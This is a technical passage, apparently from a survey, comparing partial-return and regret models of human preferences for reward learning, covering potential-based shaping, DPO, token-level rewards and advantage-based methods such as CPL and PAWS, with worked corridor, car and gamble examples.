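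For full trajectories, noiseless labels leave undetermined everything that noisy labels do, plus the scale of the rewards. In some tasks they leave more undetermined, but Skalse and colleagues don't establish exactly how much. They also consider people who compare lotteries (probability distributions over trajectories) and always choose the one with the higher expected return. These choices determine the rewards up to scale and shaping with equal potentials in all initial states. They would also show whether the gamble or the safe action has the higher expected return, because people could compare the two directly.

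### A defect of the model or a source of information

Two reward functions that differ only by shaping have the same optimal policies, so in that sense they describe the same task. The partial-return model predicts different choices for them, which seems like a defect. For example, researchers often test learning algorithms on preferences that a program generates from a hand-written reward function. If someone had shaped that function to speed up training, the program would simulate a person with different preferences, even though the task was the same.

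The dependence is useful, however, if people judge by the sum. Someone who values a step towards the goal at −0.5 and a step away at −1.5 would then answer differently from someone who values every step at −1. A model that gave the same prediction for both would be wrong about at least one of them, and the differences in their answers allow an algorithm to recover their rewards.

Skalse and colleagues point out that an algorithm often doesn't need to identify the rewards uniquely, because any reward function with the right optimal policies will do. Knowing the potentials is necessary for working out what a person values at each step, but it adds nothing if the goal is only to find the best policy for the task.

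The information is also reliable only if people compare segments by their summed rewards. Suppose again that people choose the segment towards the goal 88 percent of the time. They may be adding up rewards of −0.5 and −1.5, or they may give every step a reward of −1 but also care about where the agent ends up. The partial-return model allows only the first explanation, so an algorithm that uses it will attribute a potential to people who may never have had one in mind. This single pair can't distinguish the explanations, and more answers to the same question would only make the estimate of the potential more precise.

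Skalse and colleagues list this among the limits of their results, which assume that the data follow the model exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the same problem for algorithms that infer rewards from a person's actions instead of comparisons. They argue that no simple model will fully capture how human preferences produce behaviour, so it is important to know whether a slightly wrong model leads to small or large errors in the rewards. They cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour could cause large errors, though the errors shrank as the models improved.

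The information reading is therefore correct if its assumption holds. Supporting that assumption requires evidence about how people judge clips, which the theorems don't provide.

### Complete responses to one prompt

Language models are the most widely used systems trained on human comparisons. A person typically sees one prompt and two complete responses and picks the better one. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known projects treat each response as a segment of length 1, in which the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode then ends. Shaping adds 0 − Φ(prompt) to the reward of both responses, so the predicted preference never changes.

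Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the same fact without potentials. They define two reward functions r and r′ as equivalent if r(x, y) − r′(x, y) depends only on the prompt x and not on the response y. Equivalent functions predict the same preferences between responses to one prompt, because the difference cancels. They also lead to the same optimal policy. The policy here maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, which is usually the language model before this stage of training. If λ is the strength of the penalty (the paper writes β), the optimal policy is

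π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + λ ln Z(x)

Calculating Z(x) would require summing over all possible responses, which takes far too much computation. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the remaining logarithm as the reward in the preference model and adjusts the language model's probabilities to fit people's choices. It needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

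Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 2 and 1. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and λ is 1. The optimal policy chooses the first with probability 0.73, and the log ratios of its probabilities to the reference model's are 0.38 and −0.62. These are the original rewards minus ln Z(x), which is 1.62. Their difference is still 1, so the preference model again predicts 0.73. Adding 100 to both rewards would change Z(x) but not the policy or the prediction. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every set of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one with this logarithmic form. DPO therefore uses one reward function from each set and can still represent every pattern of preferences that the preference model allows.

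The term λ ln Z(x) cancels only when both responses share a prompt. If people compared responses to different prompts, the term would differ between the responses, and people's choices would provide information about it.

### Rewards for single tokens

A language model produces a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an action. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and a special token ends the response. The paper extends the definition of equivalence so that two token-level reward functions are equivalent if they differ by Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) at every token.

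Two complete responses to the same prompt have the same start and end in terminal states, so they pass the test. Shaping adds −Φ(prompt) to each, whether it has three tokens or thirty. A fixed bonus for every token changes the prediction, because a thirty-token response receives ten times as much bonus as a three-token one. Such a bonus is therefore not potential-based shaping with a terminal potential of zero.

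The DPO formula also carries over to single tokens. In the 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues derive

λ ln[π*(token) / π_ref(token)] = r + V*(next state) − V*(current state)

π* is the optimal policy, and V* is the optimal value in the task with the penalty, so it differs from the V* of the original rewards alone. The right-hand side is the token's reward with shaping, where V* is the potential. Over a complete response, the logarithms add up to the sum of the rewards minus V*(prompt). The last term cancels between two responses to the same prompt, so the logarithms and the original rewards predict the same choices. For such pairs it also makes no difference whether the model scores segments by partial return or by regret, as Knox and colleagues note for deterministic tasks, and *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives a similar equivalence for tokens.

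Comparisons of complete responses therefore can't determine how the reward is distributed over the tokens. A potential can move reward from a late token to an early one without changing any prediction. This matters for an experiment in the 2024 paper, in which Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on comparisons of summaries. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The logarithmic rewards were low at the incorrect tokens and changed little elsewhere. The result is promising, but Rafailov and colleagues describe their observations as qualitative and call for larger studies. Other token-level rewards would explain the same comparisons equally well and might be low at different tokens, so the location of the low rewards depends partly on the form that DPO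 gives them.

### Unfinished responses and continuing conversations

Because the state in this description contains the whole text so far, two different unfinished responses never end in the same state, and no response can return to its starting state. The only comparisons between different texts that pass the test are therefore those in which both texts start from the same state and end in terminal states. The shared starting state may include part of a response, so a person can compare two ways of finishing the same draft.

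Shaping can change the comparison between two unfinished responses to the same prompt. It changes the log-odds by Φ(end₁) − Φ(end₂), which can be any number. Suppose the only reward comes with the last token of a finished answer, as in much language-model training. Two drafts that stop halfway both have a partial return of 0, so the model predicts a probability of 0.5 that the first is preferred. If the shaping potential is 2 at the first stopping point and −1 at the second, the log-odds become 3 and the predicted probability rises to 0.95.

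DPO's formula has the same problem. Over an unfinished response, the logarithms add up to the sum of the rewards plus V*(end) − V*(prompt), and V*(end) doesn't cancel between the two drafts. Training DPO on such comparisons amounts to assuming that people judge each draft by its rewards so far plus the value of the point it has reached. This assumption differs from the partial-return model, though it may be closer to how people judge drafts. Rafailov and colleagues therefore state their 2024 result only for comparisons that start in the same state and end in a terminal one.

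A reply in a conversation isn't terminal if the user will answer it and later replies also earn rewards. Suppose one reply to a message asks a clarifying question and earns an immediate reward of 0, while another answers at once and earns 1. The partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the question with probability 0.27. Shaping with a potential of 3 after the question and 1 after the answer would raise this to 0.73. If people compare replies from two different conversations, the starting states also differ, so the potentials of both starting states and both ending states affect the prediction.

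A developer can avoid this by treating each reply as a separate episode that ends in a terminal state. The comparison then passes the test, but the rewards no longer cover anything later in the conversation, such as a better answer that the clarifying question made possible.

Comparing whole conversations that begin with the same message and run to their end also passes the test, because the potentials cancel along every path, however the user replies. Unpredictable replies do cause errors in DPO, because its token-level formula assumes that the current state and the chosen token determine the next state. When the user replies at random, the logarithm contains the average of V* over the possible replies instead of the value of the state that actually follows. If a reply leads with equal probability to states worth 4 and 0, the average is 2, and the sum of the logarithms is 2 too low after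 the good outcome and 2 too high after the bad one. These errors generally don't cancel between two conversations. In the 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues name extending DPO to conversations of several turns as a direction for future work.

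## Finding what a segment's sum leaves out: its start and end states

Two unfinished drafts can have the same partial return even if one is much closer to a good answer. The sum leaves out how good the segment's start and end states are. The earlier comparison between the walk from cell 5 to cell 3 and its reverse mixed these two omissions, because the segments differed at both ends.

### Four segments with the same sum

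To isolate the end state, let both segments start in cell 4 of the corridor. One agent walks through cell 3 to cell 2, and the other through cell 5 to cell 6. Both partial returns are −2, so the model predicts a probability of 0.5. The agent in cell 2 needs two more steps to reach the goal, for a total of 4. The agent in cell 6 needs six more, for a total of 8, so its walk wasted four steps.

To isolate the effect of the start state, suppose both segments end in cell 4, but one starts in cell 6 and the other in cell 2. Both partial returns are again −2, so the prediction is again 0.5. Both agents need four more steps, so they differ only in how well they could have done from their start states. The agent that started in cell 6 is on course to finish in six steps, the minimum from there. The agent that started in cell 2 is also on course for six, but it could have finished in two, so it has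 wasted four steps.

The table adds the optimal value of the end state to each sum and then subtracts that of the start state.

| Segment | Partial return | Partial return + V*(end) | Partial return + V*(end) − V*(start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| 4, 5, 6 | −2 | −8 | −4 |
| 6, 5, 4 | −2 | −6 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 4 | −2 | −6 | −4 |

Adding the end value separates the two segments that start in cell 4, but not the two that end there. Only the last column, the negated deterministic regret, separates both pairs. Someone who judged by that column, with the usual logistic noise, would choose the optimal segment in either pair with probability 0.982.

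### A car that has not yet hit the wall

The sum produces ties in the corridor, but in other cases it can favour the worse segment. Knox and colleagues describe a segment in which a car drives at high speed towards a brick wall. The segment stops just before the crash, so its partial return is 0. In the other segment, a car starts close to crashing, escapes and ends up safe, but it scrapes the wall and receives a negative reward. The partial-return model favours the segment with the car about to crash. Knox and colleagues assume that the escape was the best possible driving and suspect that most readers will prefer that segment.

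Suppose a scrape has a reward of −1, a crash has −10, everything else has 0 and nothing is random. The partial return is 0 for the doomed car and −1 for the escaping car, so the model predicts that people will prefer the doomed car with probability 0.73. Adding only the end states' values reverses this preference. The doomed car's total becomes 0 − 10 = −10, while the escaping car's stays at −1, so the log-odds are 9 in favour of the escape.

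If escaping was the car's best option, its state value under V* rises by only 1, which exactly offsets the scrape. V* assumes the best possible driving from every state, so the value at the start was already −1, the reward for the scrape. Knox and colleagues, by contrast, say that the escaping car greatly improves its state value.

The improvement is large only if the viewer has an ordinary driver in mind. If such a driver would crash four times out of five and otherwise only scrape the wall, the start state is worth −8.2, and escaping with only a scrape is an improvement of 7.2. Two people who both take the start state into account can therefore disagree about how much it matters.

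### Tasks with constant reward until the end

Knox and colleagues say the omissions matter in competitive games such as chess, go and soccer, and in tasks where the aim is to reach a goal as quickly as possible. In all of these, the reward is the same at every step until the end. If a chess player is rewarded only for the result, every segment that stops before the last move has a partial return of 0, so a segment in which the player blunders a queen has the same sum as one in which the player wins the opponent's queen.

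The corridor is a task of this kind. Of the 190 pairs of two-step segments that start outside the goal, 171 have equal partial returns. The other 19 all include the segment that reaches the goal after one step and then waits. In 110 of the 171 ties, one segment wastes more steps than the other.

Christiano and colleagues saw such ties when they used a program to label clips from Atari games with rare rewards. Both clips in a pair often had zero reward, so the program labeled them equal. These ties never made up a large majority of the data, which they attribute to using clips instead of single moments. A longer segment has more chances to include a reward, and a segment that runs to the end of the episode leaves out no later rewards.

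Their simulated robots posed less of a problem. Rewards in those tasks depend on distances, positions and speeds, so a robot that runs well typically earns more in a one- or two-second clip than one that stumbles.

### Whether the end state should count

Few dispute that a good final state should count in a segment's favour. *SP3O* gives the example of a goal-reaching task in which people usually prefer the segment that ends closer to the goal, even if the partial returns are equal. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose scoring each segment by its bootstrapped return, which is its partial return plus an estimate of the reward still to come from its last state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same score, with V* as the estimate.

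In one of Marklund and Van Roy's examples, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly, and each step gives a reward of −1. One segment is a single step towards the left edge, and the other is two steps towards the treasure. The partial-return model ranks the single step higher because its sum is −1 rather than −2. Most people would presumably prefer the two steps, but someone who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, could reasonably prefer the single step.

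The value of an end state therefore depends on what the viewer believes will happen next. Suppose someone wrongly thinks that cell 6 of the corridor has a door to the goal. For this person, the walk from cell 4 to cell 6 leaves one step to go, for a total of −3, while the walk to cell 2 still totals −4. They will choose the walk to cell 6 with probability 0.73, although they want the same thing as everyone else. An algorithm that assumes they know the corridor could infer that they value cell 6 for its own sake.

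People can still consider a segment's end state when the preference model leaves it out. Marklund and Van Roy note that a chess player may often choose segments in which the opponent loses a queen, but only because the capture makes winning more likely. An algorithm that uses the partial-return model would attribute a reward to the capture itself.

Marklund and Van Roy think that people do look ahead in this way, citing the robot experiments by Christiano and colleagues as evidence. In those experiments, agents trained on a learned reward sometimes did slightly better than agents trained on the real one, perhaps because the learned reward credited behaviour that usually came before high rewards. But the 1,400 labels behind this result came from a program that compared exact sums without looking ahead, so the result can't show how people choose.

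The racing game Enduro provides better evidence, because people supplied the labels. Christiano and colleagues told the labellers to favour clips in which the agent passes many cars. The labellers tended to go beyond this instruction by rewarding any progress towards passing, even when it had not yet led to a pass. The resulting agent outperformed one that the same team had trained on the game's own score.

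### Whether the start state should count

The case for counting the start state is that an agent doesn't choose it. A segment that begins close to the goal will often end close to it too, even if the agent acts badly. For example, suppose one segment is the optimal walk from cell 6 to cell 4, and another starts in cell 2, steps back to cell 3 and returns to cell 2. Adding the end values gives totals of −6 and −4, so the probability of choosing the optimal walk is only 0.12. The second segment wastes two steps but gets the higher total because it starts closer to the goal. Subtracting the start values changes the totals to 0 and −2 and raises the probability to 0.88.

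A recovery from a bad position can therefore show better behaviour than a poor performance from a good one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) write in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the partial-return model always assumes people judge outcomes, while a regret-based model can also account for judgements about decisions.

Marklund and Van Roy deliberately leave out the start state. In their theory, people prefer a segment if they would rather have the course of events that begins with it, including what they expect to happen afterwards. The agent that starts in cell 2 and steps back and forth will reach the goal after four steps in total, while the agent that starts in cell 6 will need six. If only arrival time matters, the wasteful segment is better.

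The right answer depends on which question people think they are answering. The example question in Knox's talk slides, *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, is which segment shows better behaviour, and this invites viewers to allow for a difficult start. Christiano and colleagues asked for the clip in which "better things happen", which does not invite that allowance. Knox and colleagues thought it plausible that people ignore the start state and tested a model in which they do, but it never led to better learned rewards than the regret model did.

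### Judging only what happens in the clip

A viewer may also judge the clip alone and ignore where the agent came from and where it is heading. Christiano and colleagues asked for something close to this. For the robot tasks, they told people to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". For Atari games, they added that it doesn't matter how the agent got into its situation, for example whether it has more lives or is on a more advanced level.

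If people followed these instructions strictly, the partial-return model would describe their choices correctly even though it leaves out both states. But the advice about lives and levels also fits a viewer who counts both states. If an agent starts a clip with three lives and still has three at the end, such a viewer gives it no credit for them, because the advantage appears in both states and cancels. The advice rules out only a viewer who values the final state without allowing for the initial one.

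Another instruction makes the same distinction. If the agent is already dead when the clip starts, labellers should treat its performance as average, but if they see it die, the clip is definitely bad. Both clips end with a dead agent, so they differ in how they began and what happened in between. A sum can represent this too if the step on which the agent dies has a negative reward.

In some tasks, a clip should get credit for a good starting position. For example, one simulated robot arm had to keep its tip close to a target throughout the clip. An arm that starts on the target and stays there does this better than one that starts far away and moves in quickly, even if both move as well as they can. The reward at each moment depends on the arm's current position, so subtracting the value of the start state would remove part of what the designers wanted people to judge.

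### Segments that begin in different states

Christiano and colleagues recognised that different starting states cause difficulty. Wilson and colleagues had earlier assumed that a system could start from any reasonable state the experimenter chose. Christiano and colleagues did not, because in their tasks the agent could never reach most randomly chosen states. They took clips from the agent's own behaviour instead, so the two clips in a comparison generally began in different states. They wrote that this "complicates the interpretation of human comparisons", but that their algorithm overcame the difficulty even with labellers who did not understand how it worked.

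Their evidence is that training succeeded. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robot agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. This shows that different starting states did not prevent learning, but not how much they hindered it. The team removed several parts of the method one at a time to see which ones mattered, but never compared pairs that share a starting state with pairs that don't.

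If both segments start in the same state, that state's value cancels and the disagreement about whether to count it has no effect. The datasets in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* have this property, so they can show whether people care about the end state but not whether people account for the start state.

Similarly, the end values cancel if both segments end in the same state. Marklund and Van Roy tested this with simulated people on a grid of 25 cells. When the segments in each pair ended in different states, the algorithm needed about 15,000 comparisons to estimate rewards between 0 and 1 with a typical error of 0.1. It learned faster when all segments ended in the same state, especially if the simulated people gave a lot of weight to the future.

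### Rewards that already pay for progress

So far, the partial returns in the corridor have used a reward of −1 per step. After shaping with Φ = V*, the optimal segment in each of the two pairs sums to 0 and the wasteful one sums to −4, as in the last column of the table. The partial-return model then favours the optimal segment both in the pair that starts in cell 4 and in the pair that ends there.

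The preference model still only adds up rewards, so the omission comes from the reward representation. A different representation with the same best policy can remove the omission, but it can also make the problem worse. Shaping with −V*, for example, would give the wasteful segment the higher sum in both pairs.

In the car example, shaping with V* moves the penalty for the crash to an earlier moment. The doomed car receives −10 as soon as the crash becomes unavoidable, which happens within the segment. The escaping car still receives −1 for the scrape but gains 1 for reaching safety. The sums are therefore −10 for the doomed car and 0 for the escaping car.

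Whether the partial-return model leaves anything out thus depends on whether the rewards people have in mind already include credit for progress. Knox and colleagues could control for this because they taught people the rewards first. They found that changes in state value influenced choices independently of the summed reward.

No reward function can make the sum include the end value without also subtracting the start value. If an agent walks from cell 4 to cell 2 and back, the sum for the whole trip must equal the total for its two halves. Partial return plus end value fails this test in the unshaped corridor. The halves score −4 and −6, for a total of −10, but the whole trip scores −8. The totals differ because the first half ends at cell 2, so adding the halves also counts that cell's value of −2. With the start value subtracted, the halves score 0 and −4, which add up to the whole trip's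 score of −4.

Marklund and Van Roy therefore fit two functions to people's choices, one for the rewards of single steps and one for the value of the last state. If people judge by partial return alone, the second function can be zero everywhere and the method still recovers suitable rewards. The method also recovers suitable rewards if people judge by regret, as long as they and the agent have the same correct beliefs about the environment. In that case, rewards for progress explain the choices without a separate value for the last state.

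## Shaping with optimal values to turn the sum into negated regret

Shaping the corridor's rewards with Φ = V* produced sums that accounted for both ends of a segment. This works in any deterministic task, because the shaped sum equals the segment's negated regret. When chance affects the transitions, the two can differ, and the shaped sum then depends on luck as well as on the agent's decisions.

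### Putting V* into the endpoint term

With Φ = V*, the shaped reward of a step from s to s′ is

r(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

V* is zero in terminal states, where no further reward follows, so this potential satisfies the rule for tasks that end. Without discounting, the values of the middle states cancel, and a segment with partial return R has a shaped sum of

R + V*(end) − V*(start)

Deterministic regret is V*(start) − [R + V*(end)], the negative of the shaped sum. For the walk from cell 5 to cell 3, the shaped sum is −2 + (−3) − (−5) = 0. For the reverse walk, it is −2 + (−5) − (−3) = −4. The regrets are therefore 0 and 4. Knox and colleagues give the same numbers for a similar pair on a grid in their 2023 paper.

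If the values, the shaping and the sum all use the same discount factor, a segment of n steps has a shaped sum of

R_γ + γⁿV*(end) − V*(start)

where R_γ is the discounted partial return. This is again the negated deterministic regret, now with discounting. At γ = 0.9, V* is −4.095 in cell 5 and −2.71 in cell 3, and both segments have a discounted partial return of −1.9. The shaped sums are

−1.9 + 0.81 × (−2.71) + 4.095 = 0

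−1.9 + 0.81 × (−4.095) + 2.71 = −2.51

The potential has to be the optimal value, V*, for the right discount factor. The negative distance to the goal equals V* only without discounting. At γ = 0.9, using it as the potential would give the first segment a shaped sum of 0.67 instead of 0.

### Why the best possible score is zero

If transitions are deterministic, an agent that completes a segment and then acts optimally gets a return of R_γ + γⁿV*(end) from the start state. This can't be higher than V*(start), the best return available from there, so the shaped sum, which is the first quantity minus the second, is never above zero. It is zero if every action in the segment was optimal and negative otherwise.

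The same is true of each step. In a deterministic environment, r + γV*(s′) is the optimal action value Q*(s, a), so the shaped reward of a step is its optimal advantage A*(s, a). In the undiscounted corridor, this is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away.

The plain sum has no such fixed maximum. A partial return of −2 is the best possible result for two steps in most of the corridor, but it would be poor in a task where two good steps earn 50.

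The fixed maximum also makes a mismatch in discounting less harmful. If the values and the shaping use γ = 0.9 but the preference model adds up the shaped rewards without discounting, the two corridor segments score 0 and −2.63. The optimal segment still scores zero, and no segment can score more. With other potentials, the middle states could make the model predict the wrong preference. The order of two suboptimal segments can still change, because an undiscounted sum counts a late mistake as heavily as an early one.

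### When regret and the plain sum agree

In a deterministic task, regret and partial return predict the same choice between two segments that start in the same state and end in terminal states. The end values are zero and the start values cancel, so only the partial returns are left.

For example, an agent in cell 4 of the undiscounted corridor can walk straight to the goal and wait there for two steps, or step back to cell 5 first and arrive two steps later. The partial returns are −4 and −6, and the negated regrets are 0 and −2. The difference is 2 in both cases, so both models predict that people will choose the direct route with probability 0.88. The models agree whenever V* changes by the same amount over both segments, as it does when the segments have the same start and the same end.

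### A gamble with two outcomes

When outcomes are random, the shaped sum can differ from negated regret. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble that gives a reward of 11 or −10 with equal probability, and then the episode ends. The gamble has an expected reward of 0.5, so it is the better action and V* in the start state is 0.5.

| Action and outcome | Reward | Reward after shaping with V* | Optimal advantage |
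|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and win | 11 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Gamble and lose | −10 | −10.5 | 0 |
| Play safe | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The shaped reward depends on the observed outcome, and its negative is the deterministic regret, which is −10.5 after a win and 10.5 after a loss. Regret proper uses the optimal advantage, which depends only on the decision. Gambling was the optimal decision, so its regret is zero whether the agent wins or loses.

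The two are linked by an average over the possible next states:

A*(s, a) = average of [r(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)] − V*(s)

For the gamble, the average of 10.5 and −10.5 is 0. Knox and colleagues (2022) obtain regret proper by adding a correction for luck to each step's deterministic regret. The correction is r + V*(s′) − Q*(s, a), which is how much better the outcome was than the action's average. It is 10.5 after a win and −10.5 after a loss, so regret is zero in both cases.

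The two versions predict very different choices. If people judge by the shaped sum, they will almost always choose a winning gamble over a losing one, and will choose the safe action over a losing gamble with probability 0.99995. If they judge by regret proper, they are indifferent between a winning gamble and a losing one, and choose the losing gamble over the safe action with probability 0.62.

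Potential-based shaping can't remove this difference. All three segments start in the same state and end in terminal states, so no potential can change how they compare. A shaped sum can also exceed zero when outcomes are random. If the prize were 9, the safe action would be optimal and V* would be 0, but an agent that gambled and won would have a shaped reward of 9.

Which version fits depends on whether people judge decisions or outcomes. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, and that training or interface design can influence which they do. They note that deterministic regret seems suitable for people who judge outcomes, since it includes the start and end values but doesn't remove the effects of luck.

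An appendix to the 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues derives a link between V*-shaping and the optimal advantage that yields regret itself. It starts from the result that shaping lowers every Q*(s, a) by Φ(s). With Φ = V*, the new optimal action value is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is A*(s, a). The highest advantage in any state is zero, so the new optimal value is zero everywhere. An action's value is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, which is now zero, so the expected immediate reward must equal A*(s, a).

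This derivation treats the shaped reward as a function of the state and action alone, so it gives the average over outcomes, which is 0 for the gamble. The shaped rewards the agent would receive are 10.5 and −10.5. Both versions have the same optimal policies because expected returns depend only on the averages, but they give an observed segment the same total reward only if chance did not affect it.

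### The same regret for every shaped reward

Shaping changes partial returns but not regret. Any potential Φ that is zero in terminal states lowers both Q*(s, a) and V*(s) by Φ(s), so the optimal advantages don't change. Regret is the negated sum of these advantages, so it doesn't change either, whether transitions are deterministic or stochastic.

A similar calculation covers the shaped reward of each observed transition. Let r′ be the reward r after shaping with Φ, so that its optimal value is V*′ = V* − Φ. If we shape r′ again, this time with V*′, we get

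r′ + γV*′(s′) − V*′(s)
= [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[V*(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V*(s) − Φ(s)]
= r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

Φ cancels out, so any two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping become the same function once each is shaped with its own optimal values.

In the corridor, the potential cV* with c = −1 gives each step towards the goal a reward of −2 and each step away a reward of 0. The optimal value under these rewards is minus twice the distance. Shaping with it adds 2 to each step towards the goal and subtracts 2 from each step away, so the rewards become 0 and −2. At c = 0.5, the rewards are −0.5 and −1.5 and the optimal value is minus half the distance, so shaping with it again gives 0 and −2. At c = 1, the rewards are already 0 and −2 and the optimal value is zero everywhere, so shaping with it changes nothing.

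The regret model predicts a probability of 0.982 for the segment towards the goal at every c, while the partial-return model's predictions ranged from 0.018 to 0.982. Shaping the reward function to speed up training also doesn't change the labels given by a program that uses regret to simulate people's preferences. The scale of the rewards still affects the predictions, as it does in the partial-return model.

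The cost of this invariance is that regret-based choices contain no information about potentials.

### What choices based on regret determine

These choices do determine which policies are optimal. Knox and colleagues prove this for infinite data that include every pair of segments of a given length, if people choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time. The choices then rank the segments by regret. The lowest possible regret is zero, so the top-ranked segments are exactly those in which every action was optimal, and they show which actions are optimal in each state.

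The proof holds even when people choose without noise. People who choose by regret then prefer both outcomes of the gamble to the safe action when the prize is 11, and prefer the safe action to both outcomes when the prize is 9. If they choose by partial return instead, their choices are the same for both prizes.

A constant bonus per step can also change preferences computed from regret, while often leaving those computed from equal-length sums unchanged. The earlier bonus of 2 per step at γ = 0.9 made pacing forever the best policy in the corridor. From cell 1, the step into the goal and the step away have equal rewards with or without the bonus, so the partial-return model predicts 0.5 in both cases. The bonus changes the advantages of the two steps from 0 and −1.71 to −9 and 0, so the preference predicted from regret reverses along with the best policy.

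### Estimating V* while the rewards are unknown

The calculations so far take V* as given, but V* depends on the rewards, which the algorithm has yet to learn. The algorithm would have to solve the task for its current guess at the rewards, predict people's choices, adjust the guess and solve the task again. Knox and colleagues made 30,000 passes through the data in some of their grid experiments, and solving the task again on each pass would take a lot of planning even in a small grid.

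Their 2022 paper avoids most of this work by estimating values from a fixed set of policies. Knox and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each transition, for example whether the agent took a step or arrived at a certain place. Only the weights are unknown. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a set of policies. Knox and colleagues generated random reward functions and estimated an optimal policy for each.
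2. Calculate each policy's successor features. These are the expected totals of every feature from each state, and after each action, if the agent follows the policy from then on.
3. Fit the weights to people's choices. For any weights, multiplying them by the successor features gives the value of every policy in the set. The highest of these values serves as the estimate of V*, and the highest action value as the estimate of Q*.

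The second stage happens only once, so changing the weights requires no new planning. In practice, Knox and colleagues replace the maximum with an average that gives high values more weight, because the learning algorithm needs estimates that change smoothly.

Suppose the corridor again has an exit in cell 6, and the features count steps, arrivals at the goal and arrivals at the exit. From cell 4, one policy in the set takes four steps to the goal and the other takes three to the exit. With weights of −1 for each step, 10 for the goal and 5 for the exit, the policies are worth 6 and 2, so the estimate of V* is 6. If fitting raises the exit's weight to 12, the second policy's value and the estimate both rise to 9.

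The quality of the estimate depends on which policies are in the set. With only the first policy, the estimated value of cell 6 would be −6 + 10 = 4, while stepping through the exit would have an action value of −1 + 12 = 11. The estimated advantage of that step would be +7, although no true advantage is above zero. With a good set, the method recovers the values of both endpoints and averages over chance outcomes.

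The main simulated test used 100 randomly generated, deterministic grids. Each preference model labelled its own training data and then learned from it. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour in more grids at every dataset size, with and without noise, and 86 percent of the comparisons were significant at the 5 percent level. Since the labels always fitted the model that learned from them, this shows that regret-based labels are more informative but doesn't show that people choose by regret. Tests with human labels also favoured the regret model.

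The method is harder to apply outside small tasks with known features. In 2023, Knox and colleagues wrote that learning a reward function from regret remains a research problem in settings such as language models, because the algorithm must re-estimate the optimal advantage each time the rewards change.

### Learning the advantage without the reward

An algorithm can also learn advantages directly, without learning a reward function. Negated regret is the sum of A*(s, a) over the steps of a segment, so the algorithm can fit a function of states and actions whose sums explain people's choices. Knox and colleagues describe this method in their 2023 paper. The agent then takes the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, which requires neither V* nor further policy training. The fitting procedure is the same as under the partial-return model, but users of that model would interpret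 the result as a reward and train a policy on it.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, go one step further and learn the policy itself. They use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns a bonus for keeping its actions random. The optimal policy then takes better actions more often but still takes worse ones sometimes, and its probabilities reveal the advantages:

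A*(s, a) = α ln π*(a | s)

Here α is the weight of the bonus for randomness. Suppose α is 1 and the two actions in a state have optimal values of −4 and −6 in this framework. The optimal policy takes them with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, whose logarithms are −0.13 and −2.13. The logarithms still differ by 2, as the values do, but the better action's advantage is no longer exactly zero because V* now includes the bonus.

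Replacing each advantage in the regret model with this logarithm gives a preference model that contains only the policy:

P(first preferred to second) = logistic function of [α × sum of ln π over the first segment − α × sum of ln π over the second]

Training makes the actions in the chosen segment more probable relative to those in the other segment. It is ordinary supervised learning, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The score accounts for the values of both endpoints, though neither has to be calculated, and luck doesn't affect the score because it depends only on states and actions. All of this assumes that people judge by regret in the maximum-entropy sense.

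*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes a variant that replaces the bonus for randomness with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The advantage then corresponds to the log of the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, as in DPO's token-level formula. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also proposes negated regret as the score for language models.

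### Using only the total advantage of a segment

A learned advantage function may rank segments correctly but still be wrong about single steps. In the corridor segment 4, 5, 4, the step away has an advantage of −2 and the step back has an advantage of 0. A function that gives them 0 and −2 instead has the same sum, but it penalises the step that corrected the mistake. Shaping the true advantages with a potential of 2 in cell 5 would produce these numbers. Comparisons with segments that start or end in cell 5 could expose the error, but a small dataset may contain few of them.

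Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, therefore use the learned function only for whole segments. Like Knox and colleagues, they assume that people judge by the sum of advantages, so the total includes the effect of both endpoint values. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded segments, each weighted by exp(total advantage / constant). If the constant is 1, a segment with a total of 0 has weight 1, and one with a total of −2 has weight 0.14.

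A small constant concentrates the weight on a few segments, while a large one makes the policy imitate good and bad segments almost equally. Taranovic and colleagues set the constant indirectly by choosing how many segments should effectively contribute, for example 10 percent of the data. With 500 comparisons, 10 percent worked best in their tests on three tasks, but with 50 comparisons the policy needed a larger share.

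The main experiment covered ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door or pressing a button. The recorded behaviour came from four policies of different quality. The table gives average success rates in percent.

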